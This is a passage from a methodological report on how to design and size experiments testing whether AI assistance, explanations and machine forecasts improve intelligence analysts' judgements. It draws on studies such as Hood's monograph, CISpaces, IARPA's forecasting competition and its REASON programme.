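| Timing | The same words, shown before or after the analyst's own judgement | Analysts who see them later may also spend longer on the case |
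| Model of the analyst | Suggestions based on her own reading history against suggestions based on a colleague's | Any suggestions may help, whoever they suit |

Experimenters should assign analysts to versions of the software at random. If analysts could choose, the keenest might all pick the newest version, and the effects of their enthusiasm would look like effects of the software.

The researchers should record whether each final judgement and the machine's answer were right, to count how often analysts followed good and bad advice. They should also record how long each case took and a rating of how demanding it was. To learn what an analyst believes about the machine, they can show her new cases at the end and ask which ones the machine will get wrong.

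Six designs are available, and each suits different questions.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory task with students or online workers | How people in general respond to timing, wording and errors | Participants lack analysts' knowledge and habits |
| Invented case with a known answer | Whether analysts catch particular errors | The case may be tidier than real reporting |
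| Forecasts that later resolve | Accuracy about real events | Results are slow, and the score ignores the reasoning |
| Experts' evaluation of a prototype | Faults in the design, and whether analysts want the tool | Opinions can differ from performance |
| A person secretly playing the machine | Whether an ability would help, before anybody builds it | The person may be slower or more tactful than software |
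| Randomised trial at work | Effects on real tasks | Often nobody knows the right answer |

### Invented cases and invented machines

The National Intelligence University monograph used the second design. Hood recruited 75 imagery analysts and asked them to count the four-door cars in four blurred satellite pictures. He scored their answers against a count agreed by two other analysts. Each participant also received a count from an AI. One group saw only that count, while the other also saw statistics for six models and instructions for finding the one that fitted best. The 47 analysts who finished had about eight years' experience on average. Those given the statistics and instructions had an average error of 3.9, compared with 6.1 for the others.

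This result supports explanations less strongly than it appears to. There was no real AI, and Hood generated the counts at random around the true number. Both groups followed the counts about equally closely, so the fuller version probably did not help by showing people which counts were accurate. It may have prompted them to look more carefully at the pictures. A table of model statistics is also an odd way to explain a count of cars. An analyst could check the count more easily if the machine drew a box round each car.

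The monograph is inconsistent about which group felt it relied more on the AI. According to the summary, it was the analysts who saw the fuller version, but in the detailed results it was the other group. Either way, how much the analysts felt they relied on the AI did not match their behaviour.

In a second experiment, 124 current and former business analysts and editors at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted mistakes in written passages. Half could choose between the simple and full versions of the AI's advice. Hood reports that people who chose the simple version did as well as those who were given the full version without a choice. But 89% of the people with a choice finished the task, compared with 45% of the others. Although people were randomly assigned, the groups may no longer have been comparable after so many dropped out, because those who finished without a choice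 may have been unusually patient or skilled.

Hood's findings about experts and non-experts came from 260 online workers, who played film executives deciding which films to make. Some received tips that helped them in a short test and so came to feel expert, while others received irrelevant tips. This design can show how feeling expert affects people, but not the effect of years spent reading satellite images.

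An experimenter who invents the machine's output has full control over its mistakes. In a related method, called "Wizard of Oz", a hidden person plays the machine. For example, a colleague who knows what the analyst has read could decide when to interrupt her. If even this colleague's interruptions did not improve her work, building software to do the same would probably be a waste of money. In both methods, the mistakes may differ from those of real software, and the experimenter should tell participants about the deception afterwards.

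### How many analysts an experiment needs

Suppose analysts working alone are right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and the agency wants to detect a rise to 70%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%. The 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The middle term measures how much single judgements vary.

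Thirty-five analysts answering ten questions each would give 350 judgements, but these would not be independent, because a good analyst tends to be right on many questions. If the correlation between judgements by the same analyst is 0.2, the number of judgements needed grows by a factor of 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2, or 2.8. The agency then needs about 988 judgements in each group, which means 99 analysts per group and 198 in all.

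Asking each analyst more questions soon stops helping.

| Questions per analyst | Analysts needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 353 |
| 10 | 99 |
| 20 | 85 |
| 40 | 78 |
| No limit | 71 |

Having every analyst work both with and without the machine helps much more, because differences between people largely cancel out. With five questions each way, the agency would need 353 × 0.8 / 5, or about 57 analysts in total. This assumes that the machine helps everyone by a similar amount and that using it does not affect later work. The second assumption is doubtful for explanations, because an analyst who has learned that the machine mistakes floating docks for submarines will still know this when she starts the next set of questions.

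Small experiments can detect only large effects. With 24 analysts in each group (roughly the number who finished Hood's first experiment) and ten yes-or-no questions per analyst, the agency would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 79%. It would usually miss a rise from 60% to 70%.

The most important judgements are those analysts make when the machine is wrong, but experiments produce few of them. If the machine is wrong on one question in ten, an analyst who answers ten questions sees one error. Detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors that analysts catch would then take about 95 analysts per group. If each analyst saw four errors in 20 questions, about 38 per group would be enough. But a machine that is wrong a fifth of the time may make analysts more wary, so the experiment could overestimate the share of errors they would catch from a more reliable one.

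### What a handful of analysts can show

Toniolo and colleagues evaluated their tool, CISpaces, with only six analysts, from Britain and the United States. Analysts use it to draw the arguments that connect evidence to hypotheses, to ask a crowd for information and to trace where each item came from. The six watched a ten-minute video of the tool without using it themselves, then answered 35 multiple-choice and 17 open questions.

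Most of the analysts' answers were favourable, but they had doubts about how much time the tool would take. One thought that drawing the diagrams would increase the time required "tenfold". In the abstract, Toniolo and colleagues conclude that the tool's methods "advance performance in intelligence analysis", though the study did not measure performance. The answers do support their weaker claim in the discussion, that the methods have the potential to do so. They also tried to estimate which opinions predicted a willingness to adopt the tool. In their results, finding it easy to use made analysts consider it less useful, which contradicts most such research. They attribute this to the small sample.

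Six analysts can still find faults in a tool. If a problem would trouble 30% of analysts, there is an 88% chance (1 − 0.7⁶) that at least one of the six encounters it. But they have to use the tool themselves, because they can't tell from a video that a button is in the wrong place or that a search takes a minute.

This arithmetic supports the case for cheaper evaluation made by Dstl, the British defence laboratory. Dstl distinguishes puzzles, which have checkable answers, from mysteries, such as a country's foreign policy in ten years. Controlled experiments suit puzzles better. For urgent military needs, Dstl accepts rougher and faster methods. Its staff interview analysts, map the cues and decisions in the analysts' work, and try software in the field, changing it after each round of feedback.

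Dstl also recommends the NASA Task Load Index, a short questionnaire on how demanding a task is. Analysts can fill it in before a system arrives, soon afterwards and then at intervals, which shows whether any extra workload at the start fades as they learn the system. Dstl advises promising them that nobody is reviewing their performance, and strictly keeping that promise. It also wants users to help decide what the evaluation measures.

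These methods are a sensible first stage, because six analysts can show that software is unusable before anyone recruits 198 to test it. But they can't show whether analysts catch the machine's errors. Dstl notes that people may get bored when technology is too helpful, and then report their own experience inaccurately. A bored analyst might describe her workload as light because she had stopped checking the machine's output. An agency could add a few old cases with known answers to the field trial, clearly labelled as practice, and count how many of the machine's mistakes she catches.

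### Forecasts that resolve

Online forecasters can provide the large number of participants that agencies lack. IARPA's Hybrid Forecasting Competition tested whether adding machine forecasts would improve people's predictions of world events. *Assessing Amazon Turker and automated machine forecasts in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition* (Beger and Ward, 2018) describes the first trial, in which volunteers, paid online workers and an automated system made forecasts on more than 150 questions. The programme finished its research in May 2020, and IARPA reports that it achieved a 10% increase in accuracy over a baseline of human forecasts.

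The second trial shows why that figure should be interpreted cautiously. It ran from April to November 2019 and covered 398 questions. One team randomly assigned 547 online workers to three groups. A separate control group of 538 people used another platform, which had no charts or machine forecasts. Scores in the table are adjusted for the difficulty of each question, so that 0 is average and lower is better.

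| What forecasters saw | Average score | Score at the edge of the best quarter |
|---|---|---|
| No charts or machine forecasts (control) | −0.02 | −0.49 |
| Charts of past data | 0.05 | −0.47 |
| Charts and a machine forecast | 0.04 | −0.54 |
| Charts and machine forecasts they could adjust | 0.00 | −0.51 |

The machine forecast made almost no difference on average, although the best forecasters seem to have benefited from it. People rarely used the controls for adjusting the forecast.

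The team then combined individual forecasts into a single one for each question. Its best method had a Brier score of 0.307, a 10% improvement on the 0.340 of the best method using only the control group. But the team's method also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people, and it weighted them differently. The team estimated that the extra people and the weighting produced about 97% of the improvement, and that adding machine forecasts at the last step produced the rest. The machine may have contributed more, because some of the people had seen its forecasts before making their own. Even so, the 10% figure reflects all the differences between the two systems, so it does not measure the benefit of the machine.

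In the trial, the machine's scores and those of the best human combination had a correlation of only 0.3 across questions, so each often did well where the other did badly. This is a reason to keep trying, because a system that could predict which would do better on each question would beat both. The team made only slight progress in predicting this.

Language models make forecasting tests harder to run. Researchers can't simply reuse old questions, because a model's training data may include the outcomes. New questions take time to resolve. Those in the second trial stayed open for 87 days on average, and the agency may replace the model in that time.

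### Grading reports that have no answer key

Forecasting scores don't measure the quality of an analyst's arguments. IARPA began funding tests of reasoning tools in January 2017, when it launched CREATE, a 4.5-year programme. *Co-Arg* (2018) describes one of these tools, whose users first had to learn a theory of evidence and how to draw its diagrams. If they outperformed a control group, the training rather than the software could be the reason, so a fair comparison would give the control group an equally long course without the software.

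The agency's later programme avoids much of this training because its software would work inside a word processor. IARPA's *REASON* page compares the planned software to an automated grammar checker, but for evidence and reasoning. It would comment on an analyst's draft without writing the report, and would find relevant evidence that the analyst has not cited. HSToday lists its other two tasks as finding strengths and weaknesses in the draft's reasoning and writing comments that help the analyst improve it. DefenseScoop's *IARPA to develop novel AI that automatically generates tips* describes a plan for two phases, of 24 and 18 months.

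An independent team tests the software. IARPA told bidders in 2023 that each round would use about 25 problems for each task. To score the search for evidence, the testers look through the documents themselves, then add any good evidence that the competing systems found, so a system gets credit for finding something the testers missed. A system scores higher for putting relevant items near the top of its list and lower for repeating the same point.

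Each phase ends with a "final exam" in which people write reports. Raters score the reports on six of the nine American tradecraft standards: sourcing, uncertainty, assumptions, alternatives, logic and accuracy. They can apply most of these standards even if the right answer, such as whether the shipyard was building a submarine, is never known.

Raters must not mistake good prose for good reasoning. IARPA requires the software itself to distinguish "well-written" from "well-reasoned" reports. Raters should not know which reports were written with the software's help, although the style might reveal this. The control group could use an assistant that improves only the wording, so that better prose alone would not make the software look successful.

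One bidder doubted that the exam would have enough participants to detect a difference. IARPA replied that the details would come later and that individuals, not teams, would write the reports. The doubt was reasonable, but a score on a scale gives more information than a yes-or-no answer. If each analyst writes one report, about 63 analysts per group would be enough to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power.

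The exam is the only test with human users, and IARPA warned bidders not to expect the software to have enough contact with any one person to learn from them. This makes REASON poorly suited to testing whether a machine benefits from modelling its analyst, though it can test comments on a draft. The programme's page gives no results.

### Stand-ins for secrets and for analysts

A testbed is a fixed collection of cases, software and scoring rules for comparing different systems. A testbed for analysis needs a substitute for classified reports, so REASON uses at least 25 years of articles from at least 20 major news organisations. The testers also run the systems on classified documents, retraining them where necessary, but developers, even those with clearances, receive only unclassified summaries of those results.

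Testing on both collections is a strength of the programme, because news articles are an imperfect substitute for secret reports. Editors have usually checked a news article, while a secret report may come from a source who is guessing or lying. An analyst in Toniolo and colleagues' study pointed out that a single piece of information can arrive in several versions and look like several pieces. A testbed could reproduce this with three reports about the shipyard that all trace back to one welder. Invented reports also prevent a language model from reproducing an answer from its training data, as it might with an old news story.

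Students and online workers also stand in for analysts. Toniolo and colleagues describe a 2016 study by Baber and colleagues, who watched professional analysts and students try to identify suspects in a criminal case. The two groups differed in how they built, used and shared their understanding of the case. A display that helped students to organise the evidence might therefore hinder an analyst.

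How well students' results apply to analysts probably depends on what the experiment measures. Caruso and colleagues found that the rarity of targets affects professional searchers about as much as novices. Students are therefore reasonable substitutes for analysts in a first study of anchoring or missed targets, but poor ones when the outcome depends on noticing that a ship's name is wrong for its class. Researchers could run the same experiment on 200 students and 30 analysts. The analysts would be too few to give a precise result, but a large difference between the groups would show that the students' results could not be trusted.

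### Trials at work and models that change

The closest equivalents to a workplace trial with analysts come from other professions. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which AI tools improved the quality and efficiency of realistic legal work. A legal memo resembles an intelligence report in that readers judge its sources and reasoning. But an analyst's sources, unlike the statutes a lawyer cites, may be secret or intended to deceive.

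*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Data Extraction* compares two ways of extracting data from published studies, using six reviews of medical and other research as they were being carried out. In one, the language model Claude extracted the data and a person checked it. In the other, people did everything. The adjudicators did not know which process had produced the results. An intelligence agency could use the same design to test tasks such as extracting names and dates from reports, where a third person can look up the right answer.

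The study used Claude 2.1, Claude 3.0 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in turn. With this design, any improvement in later reviews could be due to the newer model, practice or easier material. All three models are now far behind the best available, so the accuracy figures are for a team that no agency would put together today.

Researchers can limit this problem by keeping a model fixed during a trial and saving everything it produces. REASON requires developers to deliver their system as a sealed package with no outside connections. This makes the test repeatable but rules out models available only over the internet, which may be the strongest. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 practitioners and identifies standard libraries of tasks and versioned testing infrastructure as emerging solutions. With these, an agency could run a new model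 on the old cases in an afternoon, then ask a smaller group of analysts to work on the cases where its answers differed from the old model's.

Some findings should still hold after the model used in the experiment is replaced. A team's average accuracy goes out of date as soon as the machine improves. The effect of seeing the machine's answer before forming a view depends more on people, so findings about it may hold for longer, but researchers should test them again when a new model's mistakes are harder to spot.

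The CIA could also run an experiment as it introduces its planned AI co-workers. If offices can't all receive them at once, the agency could randomly choose which get them first and compare those offices with the ones still waiting. This would cost little, and no office would have to wait long. But the agency would need many offices, because analysts in the same office share habits and managers. Some of those waiting might also already use other AI tools, which would weaken the comparison.

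### An experiment on the timing of explanations

Most of the experiments on timing moved the machine's answer and its explanation earlier or later together. They also don't show whether people benefit from committing to a judgement or only from having longer to think. A better experiment would separate these effects.

Analysts would work through 40 invented cases like the shipyard, each with a file of eight short reports and an answer that the case's author had fixed in advance. The machine's answers and explanations would come from a real model. The researchers would save them beforehand, so that everyone saw the same words, and would choose cases so that 30 answers were right and 10 wrong. Chance would assign each analyst to one of three groups:

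- the first sees the machine's answer as soon as it opens the file;
- the second records its own judgement before seeing the answer;
- the third waits as long as the second group usually takes, but records nothing.

In every group, half of the machine's correct answers and half of its wrong ones would come with an explanation. Each analyst would see answers with and without explanations, so differences in general skill would largely cancel out when the two are compared. Timing has to vary between groups rather than within them, because an analyst who has learned to form a view first may keep doing so.

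The main measure would be how much explanations help analysts to reject wrong answers. The following results are invented.

| | Wrong answers rejected without an explanation | With an explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown at once | 40% | 35% | −5 points |
| Answer shown after a first judgement | 50% | 65% | +15 points |

Here the explanation is worth 20 points more when it comes after the analyst's own judgement. Each analyst would see five wrong answers with explanations and five without. If the correlation between her judgements is again 0.2, the number needed in each group to detect this difference is:

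n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (2 × 0.24 × 0.8 / 5) / 0.2² ≈ 30

An experiment with three groups would need about 90 analysts, and detecting a difference of 10 points would take four times as many. At 20 minutes a case, each analyst would spend about two days on the experiment, so an agency might recruit them more easily if the cases also counted as training.

The researchers should also record how often analysts reject right answers, because explanations that made analysts reject more answers, right or wrong, would also do well on the main measure. Software can log how long analysts take and which reports they open. A few extra cases without the machine would show how well analysts do alone. At the end, the analysts would predict the machine's answers on ten new cases, to test whether the explanations had taught them where the machine fails.

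Everyone should have the same total time for each case. Zhi and colleagues found that the better order depended on how much time people had, so the agency should repeat the experiment with a tight deadline before applying the result to urgent work. If the third group did as well as the second, a short delay would be enough.
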